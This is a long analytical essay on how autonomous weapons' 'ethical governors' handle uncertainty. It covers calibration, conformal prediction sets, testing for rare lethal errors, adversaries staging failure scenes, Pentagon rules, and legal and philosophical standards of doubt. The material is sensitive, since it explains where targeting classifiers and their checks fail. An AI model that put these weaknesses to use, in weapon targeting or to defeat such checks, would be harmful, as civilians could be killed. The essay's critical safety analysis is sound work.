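For a single classifier, this amounts to a new threshold, under which the attack goes ahead only if every protected class scores below 0.04. Unlike the 0.90 in the original design, which was a round number, the 0.04 comes from data and has a known miss rate.

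The coverage follows from ranking the new picture's strangeness among the other 999. If the new picture is a random draw from the same source, its strangeness is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 99% chance of ranking 990 or below, and in those cases the right label is in the set. Ties can only make the set larger. A poorly calibrated network gets the same coverage, but with larger sets and therefore more refusals.

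The governor can wrongly approve an attack when its set of possible labels is empty. Suppose the network is very good, the designer settles for 90% coverage, and the cut-off for strangeness comes out at 0.40. If the network gives a strange object's three possible labels scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their strangeness is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. None is within the cut-off, so the set is empty. A program that checks whether every label in the set permits the attack will then approve it, because no label in the set forbids it. The designer has to make the program refuse when the set is empty.

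### What the coverage depends on

The proof needs the pictures to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new pictures together is equally likely, as with a shuffled pack of cards. A new season, camera or front breaks this condition. Correct labels then tend to get lower scores than they did in the held-out pictures, and the sets miss them more often than the chosen 1%. Opponents can also break the condition on purpose. People in Zaporizhzhia who prop plastic sheeting around propane tanks are producing pictures of a kind that the held-out set doesn't include.

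Even when the condition holds, the coverage is an average over all scenes. Suppose 90% of the scenes are open desert and 10% are towns, and the sets contain the right label in 98% of desert scenes and 18% of town scenes. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90. This meets the 90% guarantee, but coverage is only 18% when a commander sends the weapon into a town.

The error rate among approvals can also be much higher than the average error rate. With 99% coverage, about ten sets in 1,000 miss the right label, so a governor can make at most about ten wrong approvals per 1,000 scenes. If it approves attacks in only 100 of those scenes, all ten errors could be among them, and one approved attack in ten would be wrong. Doubtful scenes tend to produce large sets and refusals, so confident mistakes are concentrated among the approvals.

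A guarantee for each individual scene would be better, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explains that when inputs vary continuously, as camera images practically do, any method that is valid for each input whatever the data are like must return a trivial set, one that rules out practically nothing. The intuition is that no earlier picture matches the new one exactly, so the data can't exclude any label for it. A governor that relied on such sets would never approve an attack.

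Engineers can get a guarantee for each group they name in advance by running the recipe separately on, say, towns and deserts, or trucks and ambulances, so that each group gets its own cut-off. Grouping by the true class also keeps the guarantee valid when the mix of vehicles changes, provided each kind looks the same as before. But each group needs its own labelled pictures, at least 99 of them for 99% coverage. With fewer, the recipe has to put every label in the set. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as town, smoke or dusk, define 1,024 groups, which together need more than 100,000 labelled pictures, including some of rare combinations that nobody has photographed.

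In every group, users must still trust that someone labelled the held-out pictures correctly, that the detector found the object, and that the right class is on the network's list. If the makers left out ambulances, no set can contain "ambulance", yet the held-out pictures will still show good coverage.

### Running the rules on whole sets

A governor uses several predicates, so it has to combine several sets. If the classifier leaves two options for the vehicle, two for the crew and two for the people nearby, the rules must handle eight combinations. Several groups have studied how to do this. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) combines conformal sets with logical knowledge about the labels. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a way to run a program on every output in a network's conformal set and collect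 all the results. Bortolotti and colleagues credit Ramalingam and colleagues with an earlier method for programs that work on the boxes around detected objects.

Joint coverage gets harder to guarantee as the number of predicates grows, because each set may miss the truth. The simplest safe approach is to divide the allowed miss rate among the sets. For ten predicates with a joint coverage of 99%, each set may miss only 0.1% of the time, which requires at least 999 labelled pictures per predicate and makes every set larger.

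Bortolotti and colleagues' method shrinks the result by using the rules in both directions. It builds one conformal set for the concepts and another for the final answer. Then it deletes every combination of concepts that leads to no answer in the answer set, and every answer that no remaining combination supports. The table gives results for DeepProbLog at 90% target coverage, first with the earlier method, which deletes no combinations, then with the deletions.

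| Task | Best single guess right | Combinations in the set, earlier method | Coverage, earlier method | Combinations after deletion | Coverage after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting signs of disease on chest X-rays | 47% | 5.3 | 91% | 2.9 | 83% |
| Rating restaurants from written reviews | 18% | 75 | 90% | 53 | 83% |
| Adding digits, with a built-in reasoning shortcut | 13% | 100 | 100% | 12 | 90% |

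The third row shows the drawback of keeping the uncertainty that a reasoning shortcut creates. The earlier method returned all 100 possible pairs of digits, and a governor that had to satisfy its rules for every pair would refuse every attack. The deletions help a great deal, but they lower the coverage. With a 90% target for both sets, the method with deletions guarantees only 80% coverage for the concepts, even when the rules are complete and correct.

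A shorter list of options helps a doctor, but in a governor the deleted combinations may be the grounds for refusing an attack. Suppose the concept set for a vehicle is {military truck, ambulance} and a separate conformal set for the verdict contains only "attack permitted". The method deletes the combination with the ambulance because it leads to "forbidden", which is not in the verdict set. The governor then approves the attack because of a prediction about its own verdict. A weapon's designer should use the concept set alone and accept the extra refusals.

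It is safer to delete only combinations that can't occur in the world, such as a person both driving a lorry and lying wounded beside it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, reports that one system used knowledge of which road users, places and actions go together to make its sets up to 80% smaller without losing coverage. That result is from road scenes, where such knowledge is plentiful. A soldier hiding in an ambulance breaks the usual associations, so a designer should delete only what is physically impossible.

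### Taking another look

When the identification of a target is uncertain, a governor can also postpone the decision until it has a better image, which can help where refusing on the basis of the old image can't. Refusing whenever the confidence score is low helps least when images are poor, which is when it is most needed. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests on overhead images, abstention stopped improving accuracy when thick cloud covered the scene.

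Wu and Yu's robot planner uses a network trained on 10,047 simulated scenes of household objects on a table. With the usual planning threshold of 0.7, the planner counts a predicate as certainly true if its score p is above 0.7, certainly false if p is below 0.3, and uncertain otherwise, much like "unknown" in three-valued logic. If an uncertain predicate matters to the plan, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then scores the scene again.

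In a simulated stacking task with 50 trials, the robot succeeded 88% of the time, against 78% for a version that never took a second look and 94% for one with perfect perception. The gain from taking a second look amounts to five trials, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A higher planning threshold made the robot more cautious, but success peaked at 0.6 and fell to 82% at 0.8 and 78% at 0.9, because the robot spent too much effort looking.

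The quality of the symbols is less certain than the reported F1 suggests. Wu and Yu credit the rise in F1 from 0.28 to 0.68 to separate thresholds for each relation. But they used 0.3 for three of the four relations, and using 0.3 for all four gave an F1 of only 0.45. The remaining relation makes up less than 1% of the test cases, so something other than the thresholds probably contributed to the rise. Their overall precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65 would also give an F1 of 0.61, not 0.68.

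Wu and Yu offer a guarantee as well. They define the uncertainty of a predicate as its distance from a firm yes or no, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both have an uncertainty of 0.1. In 20 test runs, each look cut the total uncertainty by about 29%. From this they derive how many looks it takes to bring the uncertainty below a limit:

limit = 1 − planning threshold + calibration error

The paper measures calibration error as expected calibration error (ECE), which was 0.073 in its tests. It states that poor calibration leads to more looks, but its formula gives the opposite, because a larger ECE raises the uncertainty limit at which the robot stops looking. Suppose the uncertainty starts at 0.5, the planning threshold is 0.7 and each look removes 30% of the remaining uncertainty. With perfect calibration the limit is 0.3 and the robot needs two looks. With an ECE of 0.20 the limit is 0.5 and it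 needs none. The guarantee describes when the robot stops looking, and it is less informative about the scene as calibration gets worse.

The larger weakness is that the uncertainty comes from the network's own scores. If the network gives a civilian a score of 0.001, the uncertainty is also 0.001, so the planner treats "civilian nearby" as certainly false and doesn't look again. Even a score of 0.29 would count as certainly false at the planning threshold of 0.7.

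By default, after its last permitted attempt, the planner makes a plan from the predicates it is certain of and leaves out the rest. This is sensible for stacking blocks, where the worst result is a fallen block. In a weapon, an unresolved "civilian nearby" would be left out of the facts, and the prohibition that depends on it would not apply. A weapon's software should refuse at that point instead.

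### A governor for robot arms

One recent design puts uncertainty into the veto itself. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a governor for a simulated robot arm. It reads a written description of the task, and a small language model scores the description as acceptable or unsafe. The governor then computes

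risk = 0.6 × u + 0.2 × (1 − larger score) + 0.2 × variance of the two scores

where u is the score for "unsafe". If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The second term is meant to add caution when the model's confidence is low, but the third term is largest when its confidence is high, so the two nearly cancel. With the usual sample formula for the variance, the risk never differs from 0.1 + 0.6 × u by more than 0.03. The governor therefore behaves almost exactly like a plain threshold on the unsafe score, and a dangerous task that the model classifies as acceptable with high confidence gets the lowest possible risk.

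Tests on everyday moral judgements in text show how often that could happen. The model classified 73% of 2,782 descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). The paper calls the governor a conservative filter, but missed unacceptable actions, which such a filter should avoid, were more common than false alarms.

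The training record suggests that the model was overconfident. Its average log-loss fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training descriptions but rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on held-out ones. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would have a log-loss of 0.69, so the trained model must have made many confident mistakes. The governor worked from text, with no camera, and the paper reports no decision time despite the "real-time" in its title. The paper is useful evidence about how to combine scores into a veto, but it gives little indication of how well such a veto would work on images.

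### Refusing with seconds left

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to these repairs. Conformal prediction adds a few comparisons to each decision, and Wu and Yu's planner took 10 to 15 milliseconds, much less time than it takes to get a better view.

A one-way attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour has 36 seconds before impact if it recognises its target from one kilometre, the average distance that CSIS reports for combat in Ukraine. If its uncertainty about civilians started at 0.30 and each look removed 29% of what remained, as it did for the robot, the drone would need ten looks to reach a designer's target of 0.01, or one every 3.6 seconds. But the robot gained its information by changing its view. A drone flying straight at its target sees the same side of the same roof each time, so many of its looks would repeat the same mistake.

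The picture improves as the drone gets closer. A person appears ten times as wide from 100 metres as from a kilometre. At 100 metres, though, the drone's software has less than four seconds to evaluate the rules, refuse, and turn the drone away. To leave room for the turn, the software has to decide earlier, using a slightly worse picture.

Refusing to strike can still endanger people when the weapon is already in the air. A missile on a launcher can stay there, but a drone with an explosive charge and a draining battery has to come down somewhere. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on the way to its target. A governor that vetoes late therefore needs a safe place to send the weapon, and whether that place is empty of people is another predicate that depends on perception or a map.

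Refusing to fire a defensive weapon may get a ship's crew killed. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres from the ship arrives in 50 seconds. The cost formula therefore gives a lower threshold for these weapons. If letting the missile through is as bad as shooting down an airliner by mistake, the weapon should fire once the probability that the target is a missile reaches 0.5. A conformal rule that requires every label in the prediction set to be "permitted" would almost never let the weapon fire in a doubtful case. A probabilistic rule can use the lower threshold, but when the probability really is 0.5, it will be wrong half the time.

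## What testing can show about rare lethal errors

The repairs so far all depend on measurements, such as how often the classifier mistakes an ambulance for a truck. For lethal errors these rates should be very small, and smaller rates take more tests to measure.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a tester shows the weapon's software n independent scenes and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

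(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for small p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table assumes staged trials of ten minutes each, one after another, day and night.

| Clean trials | Error rate is below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.7 years |

One mistake raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 4,700 trials to claim one in 1,000.

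The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 video frames come from 30 flights, and mistakes tend to last for a whole flight, the tester has closer to 30 trials and can claim only an error rate below about 10%. Testers must restart the count whenever developers retrain the network, because the old trials tested software that is no longer in use. This matters in Ukraine, where targeting models need a constant supply of fresh battlefield data, according to CSIS.

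The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a program just met a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

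*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The United States has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only a few million miles. If some deaths did occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

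A weapon's makers may not need to show failure rates as low as an airliner's, because an army launches thousands of drones, not billions. An army could feasibly run the 3,000 error-free trials needed to show an error rate of one in 1,000 per vehicle. But the risk adds up over a flight. A drone that examines 50 civilian vehicles on each flight and wrongly approves one in 1,000 makes a wrongful attack about once every 20 flights. Reducing that to once every 1,000 flights requires an error rate of one in 50,000 per vehicle, which takes 150,000 error-free trials to show.

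Testers can measure each sensor's error rate in a few thousand trials, but they can't confirm in so few trials that two sensors' errors are unrelated. If a camera and a heat sensor each mistake one ambulance in 1,000 for a truck, makers who assume the errors are unrelated will claim that both sensors are wrong about only one ambulance in a million. If the sensors actually fail together on one ambulance in 10,000, the pair will be wrong 100 times as often as claimed, yet a run of 3,000 trials will have a 74% chance of containing no joint failure.

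Several teams sometimes write separate versions of a critical program so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't show that such versions fail independently at a rate of one failure in a billion, because nobody will see enough failures. Experiments can show that independence is false when failures are fairly common. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

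### The scores above 0.99

A commander who considers a wrongful killing 99 times worse than a missed target needs scores above 0.99 to be accurate, but a test set contains very few mistakes with scores that high. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 test pictures and gives 2,000 of them a score of 0.999. It should mislabel two of those. If it mislabels 20, its error rate is ten times what the scores imply.

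This overconfidence barely raises the expected calibration error (ECE). The gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 0.999 − 0.990, or 0.009. Because the group makes up a fifth of the answers, the gap adds 0.0018 to the ECE. The best corrected networks in Hekler and colleagues' tests had a total ECE of about 0.02.

Even the 0.0018 may disappear when the bins are wide. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) sorts scores into 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, so the top bin covers everything from 0.933 to 1. Suppose this bin also contains 3,000 answers with a score of 0.95, of which 2,868 are right. These answers are underconfident by 0.006. The bin now has 4,848 right answers out of 5,000, an accuracy of 0.9696. Its average score is also 0.9696, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

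A tester can put scores above 0.99 in their own bin, but the bin will then hold too few errors to estimate the error rate reliably. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 answers will contain no mistakes in about one test in seven, and five or more in about one in 19. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 mistakes, which means 96,000 answers in that range and 480,000 test pictures in all. The pictures must also come from the conditions the weapon will meet. In the tests on overhead images, calibration on clear pictures barely predicted calibration under cloud.

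### Who decides what the picture shows

Testers count an answer as right when it matches the label on the picture, so these figures also depend on who wrote the labels. People who study drone footage can disagree about whether a man is a fighter. The usual practice is to ask several of them and keep only the majority's answer.

Suppose 1,000 pictures each show a man with a long object on his shoulder, and 70 of 100 analysts label each one "combatant". A classifier that gives every picture a "combatant" score of 0.99 matches the majority label all 1,000 times, and its calibration error is 0.01 because it is slightly underconfident. Measured against the label of a randomly chosen analyst, the same classifier is right about 700 times and overconfident by 0.29. A governor with a threshold of 0.90 approves all 1,000 attacks, although 30 of the 100 analysts did not label the man a combatant in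 each case.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial version of this problem, with three groups of points and opinion split 70–30 on the middle group. They fitted a temperature to the majority labels. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the real split. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raises scores. With majority labels, a disputed point counts as correct if the network agrees with the majority, so moving its score closer to 1 always lowers the log-loss.

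Tao and colleagues found the same problem in photographs. They used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by about 51 people. For one common network, temperature scaling on majority labels gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, measured against the spread of people's answers. Fitting the temperature to the whole spread gave an ECE of 1.5%, and fitting it to one randomly chosen person's answer per picture did just as well. An army could therefore get most of the benefit by asking one randomly chosen analyst about each picture and keeping that answer, which takes less work than a vote.

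In a single-author preprint, Dogah found that majority labels gave worse results than the full spread of human answers in all nine combinations of model and data he tried. He measured this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's scores and the human answers. Majority labels worsened the score by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for language tasks, in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another.

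Neither study used military pictures, so it's uncertain which figure is the better guide. Deciding whether a vehicle is a truck is much like labelling a photograph, but deciding whether a man is a fighter depends more on interpretation, as the language tasks do, so the larger figure is probably the better guide for that decision.

All 100 analysts may agree on a label and still be wrong, for example if a farmer's tool looks like a rifle from above. Testers can avoid this by staging scenes with actors or by sending someone afterwards to find out who the person in the image was, but both are slow and the second is rarely possible in a war. Analysts may also agree on the facts but disagree about the law, such as whether a man delivering food to soldiers is a lawful target. More pictures won't settle that, and a developer who picks one answer for the test set is making a legal decision.

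### From label errors to forbidden attacks

The most important measure is how often the whole system makes a forbidden attack, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't give that directly. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) showed how to calculate it in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their method uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to each true class. They combine this with the controller's rules to build a *Markov chain*, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Existing software then computes the chance that the chain ever breaks a rule.

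Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead. At each step the classifier labels the scene, and the controller takes the label as true. The classifier recognises a pedestrian two times in three, and otherwise labels the scene as an object or an empty pavement. If the car starts at its top speed of ten, it has to slow down at nine steps in a row and then recognise the pedestrian at the last one. It slows down if the label is "pedestrian" or "object", which has a 12/15 chance at each step. The chance that it stops is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%, even though the classifier is right 67% of the time.

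The same method works for the drone. Suppose it is watching an ambulance, and the classifier labels it "ambulance" in 90% of looks, "military truck" in 5% and "civilian lorry" in 5%. The drone takes up to ten looks and attacks after three "military truck" labels in a row. If the looks are independent, the chance of an attack is 0.05³ for the first three looks, plus slightly less than that for each of the seven later looks at which a run of three could end, or about one in 1,050 in total. If a single "ambulance" label permanently forbids the attack, most false runs never start, and the chance falls to about one in 7,600, a sevenfold reduction with the same classifier.

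| Rule | Each look independent | The same mistake every time |
|---|---|---|
| Three "military truck" labels in a row | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 20 |
| The same, but one "ambulance" label forbids the attack | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 20 |

The last column assumes that 5% of ambulances look like trucks from every angle the drone sees. Both rules then fail for one ambulance in 20, so the extra rule doesn't help. Real cases lie in between, but if even 1% of ambulances look like trucks from every angle, the chance of failure can't be lower than one in 100.

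Besides independence, the model of Badithela and colleagues assumes that the scene doesn't change and that the error rates are the same at every distance, although a real classifier does better close up. The weapon must also have detected the ambulance already, and the error rates must be known exactly.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) deal with this last assumption in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* by replacing each error rate with a range and calculating the result for the worst case within the ranges. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work. If the 5% error rate came from five mistakes in 100 ambulances, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At 11.3%, the first rule allows an attack on about one ambulance in 100 instead of one in 1,050.

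They also have a procedure for checking the guarantee in a new place. Testers collect fresh data there and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. If that is unlikely, the guarantee no longer holds. The procedure distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in both of their case studies, a simulated vehicle following a route and a simulated car climbing a hill. They do this calculation separately for each situation the system can be in and recommend using the median as the overall result, because a few situations with little data would otherwise lower it. That is risky for a weapon, because the median can be high even when a handful of situations fail the check, and one of those might be an ambulance seen from directly above.

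Another approach simulates whole missions instead of using a confusion matrix. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) estimates the probability that a system obeys a safety rule from the share of sampled runs that obey it. The number of runs needed comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, and to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. That many simulations are feasible, but the result applies to a real weapon only if simulated images cause the same mistakes as real ones.

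### An opponent who chooses the scenes

All these calculations assume that the scenes the weapon encounters in use come from the same source as the test scenes, but in a war the opponent strongly influences what the weapon sees.

Suppose a network has passed 3,000 trials without an error, but fails on one kind of scene that makes up one scene in 2,000. On randomly chosen scenes its error rate is 0.0005, well within the bound set by the trials. An opponent who learns which kind of scene causes the failure can stage it every time, raising the error rate to nearly 1. The test result is still correct for scenes chosen as the test scenes were. Ten times as many trials would probably have exposed this weakness, but not one a hundred times rarer in the test set, and an opponent can stage a rare scene as easily as a common one.

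Opponents mostly want to hide their own vehicles, which makes the weapon overlook targets but doesn't directly kill civilians. It can still endanger civilians later, because if an army disguises its trucks as civilian lorries, the other side's developers will be tempted to retrain the network to accept slightly suspicious lorries as targets, and some of those will be civilian.

Testers can ask a team to play the opponent. Every weakness the team finds is real, and developers can fix it. If the team finds nothing in a month, that shows only that these people found nothing with the skills and time they had. The 3/n bound on the error rate doesn't apply, because nobody is drawing scenes at random. Ayeza Areej's article *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, in Homeland Security Newswire, adds that the problem gets worse if a weapon keeps learning after deployment, since camouflage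 and deception can then affect what it learns as well as what it sees. A certificate issued before deployment doesn't cover either effect.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing of the hardware and software, and evidence that the weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. The directive sets no maximum error rate, required number of trials or calibration standard. A single set of limits would not suit both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town, but the omission leaves reviewers to decide how much evidence is enough.

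The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Running 3,000 trials in that time would take 100 a day, and 300,000 would take 10,000 a day. The goal applies to general-purpose models, not to weapons as such, but the gap between the two has narrowed. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US military used large language models to identify and rank targets in Iran.

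Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argue that the laws of war are missing from the tests used to decide whether such a model is safe enough to sell. They also want states to test the model together with its data, its operators and the pace of work, because a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when staff have seconds to check each of thousands of answers. This test is harder to run than any other in this section and yields fewer independent trials.

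The Pentagon has also cut staff who work on protecting civilians. According to its report to Congress, which Shoker and Dorsey cite, its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. In the same report, the Pentagon said an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it doesn't measure how many of the assistant's answers were right.

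## How certain a weapon must be, in law and in ethics

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the laws of war set a maximum error rate. The laws of war do have rules for an attacker who is unsure. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which extends the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states.

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) similarly requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object for military action. Article 57 also requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not.

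The presumption for objects covers a building known to be a school whose present use is in doubt. It doesn't clearly cover a vehicle that might be either a military truck or a civilian lorry, so in the worked example, a civilian lorry's protection from the drone depends mostly on the duty to verify.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. For years the Pentagon denied in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, contained any presumption of civilian status. Its lawyers argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and reward enemies who hide among civilians. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This puts the burden of proof close to where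 the Protocol puts it, but the word "indicates" does not specify how strong the information must be.

### No agreed percentage

Governments and courts have described the required certainty in words. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where "substantial doubt" remains. The card of rules that American soldiers carried into Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. The same year, in its judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. US presidential guidance of 2013 on strikes outside war zones was stricter, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt.

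The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, issued guidance in 2009 on civilians who take part in fighting. It asked for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, and rejected the strict standard of a criminal trial. By this standard, a patrol under fire at night may act on less certainty than a drone that can circle for 20 minutes.

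Criminal courts also work without a numerical threshold. When the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed US federal judges in 1982, they put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90% on average, though their answers varied widely. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, suggested in 2011 that targeting law should borrow the graded standards that American courts apply to police searches, so that the information required varies with the kind of fighting. States have not adopted this or any other scale.

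An engineer still has to set the governor's confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.90 or 0.99 is therefore a legal interpretation that no treaty contains and no court has reviewed. The formula that could justify it depends on how heavily a wrongful killing is weighed against a missed target, and the law doesn't specify that ratio either.

### Whether a score can express doubt

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, think that software could in principle apply the doubt rule. In "Out of the Loop" (2013), they take doubt to mean whatever would make a reasonable attacker in the same situation hesitate. Software could calculate a level of doubt from its sensor data and hold fire when that level exceeds a threshold. They expect setting the threshold to be the hard part, because the same uncertainty may be acceptable in one situation and not in another.

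Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, takes the opposing view in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argues that the laws of war require a person to weigh the particular situation, and that a program carrying out instructions does not do this, even if its answers are good. If he is right, better calibration would not meet this requirement, because human judgement would still be missing.

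One can agree with Schmitt and Thurnher in principle and still think a softmax score is a poor measure of doubt, partly because the score covers only the question the classifier was trained to answer. If a man with a rifle walks along a field in a region where farmers carry rifles against jackals, the classifier may score "armed man" at 0.99 and be right. The legal doubt is about whether he is a fighter, and the classifier has no class for that.

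The other reason is that the duty to verify under Article 57 continues for as long as checking is feasible, whereas a threshold ends the search as soon as the score passes it. A drone with 20 minutes of battery left might score a vehicle at 0.992 against a threshold of 0.99. If the drone could feasibly circle the vehicle once and bring the side with the red cross into view, attacking without doing so breaches the duty to verify, even though the score passed the threshold. A governor could include a rule that forbids an attack while another useful look is available, but a confidence score cannot replace that rule.

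The doubt rule applies to the commander who launches the weapon, because the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines. The *Rolling text* on which governments worked in Geneva contains this principle in substance. But the commander never sees the man in the field. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an ICRC advocacy paper for governments, points out that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. The information available to a commander at launch is mostly statistics about the weapon.

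### What a calibrated 0.99 means for one person

Philosophers of law have long argued about whether statistics alone can justify acting against someone. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the best-known answer in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night and she breaks both legs, but she doesn't see the taxi's colour. Six in ten of the town's taxis belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, so Red Cab is probably to blame. Yet most people think a court should not make Red Cab pay on this evidence, although it could if a witness of ordinary reliability had seen a red taxi.

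Thomson argues that the witness's report is causally linked to the event, because the taxi's color caused her to see it as red. The company's share of the taxis has no such link, and would be the same whichever taxi was responsible. If a court relied on that share and reached the right verdict, it would have done so by luck.

A camera is more like the witness than like the count of taxis, since light from the man produced the pixels that produced the score. Thomson's argument therefore doesn't condemn confidence scores as such. It does condemn some of them, because a probability mixes the picture with the base rate, and the proportions can vary without changing the total. Three men with the same calibrated probability show this:

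| Man | Fighters among men at that place | How far the picture favours "fighter" | Probability that he is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| B | 90 in 100 | 11 to 1 | 0.99 |
| C | 99 in 100 | 1 to 1 (not at all) | 0.99 |

In every row, the odds in the middle columns multiply to 99 to 1. The only evidence against man C is where he is standing. A reliability diagram can't distinguish him from man A, because in both cases 99 of every 100 such men are fighters. A designer who knows the base rate could set a minimum for the third column as well as for the last, so that location alone could never justify an attack. Even then, the network may be responding to the trench behind the man rather than to the man, as with the huskies in the snow.

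The legal scholar Frederick Schauer denies that there is a deep difference here, arguing in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court trusts a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, which is a generalisation from other cases. On this view, a well-tested score of 0.99 is better evidence than a soldier's impression, whose error rate nobody has measured.

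David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer another diagnosis in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They ask whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. The picture of man A probably would have been different, but the evidence against man C would have been the same. They think this matters to the law mainly because of incentives. If courts punish people for belonging to a group, nobody in the group gains by behaving well. Similarly, in war, a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands needs that act to change what the weapon does. If the weapon's estimate depends almost entirely on his being in an enemy trench, he cannot save himself by surrendering.

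Martin Smith proposes a standard that is harder for classifiers to meet. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), he argues that evidence is good enough only if its being misleading would need an explanation. If a careful witness names the wrong man, there must be an explanation, such as poor light or a lie, but no explanation is needed when a lottery ticket with a 99% chance of losing wins. It is unclear which case a classifier's mistake resembles. Smoke on the lens would explain one error, but if testers have already found that one in 100 answers at a given confidence score is wrong, they would expect another such error.

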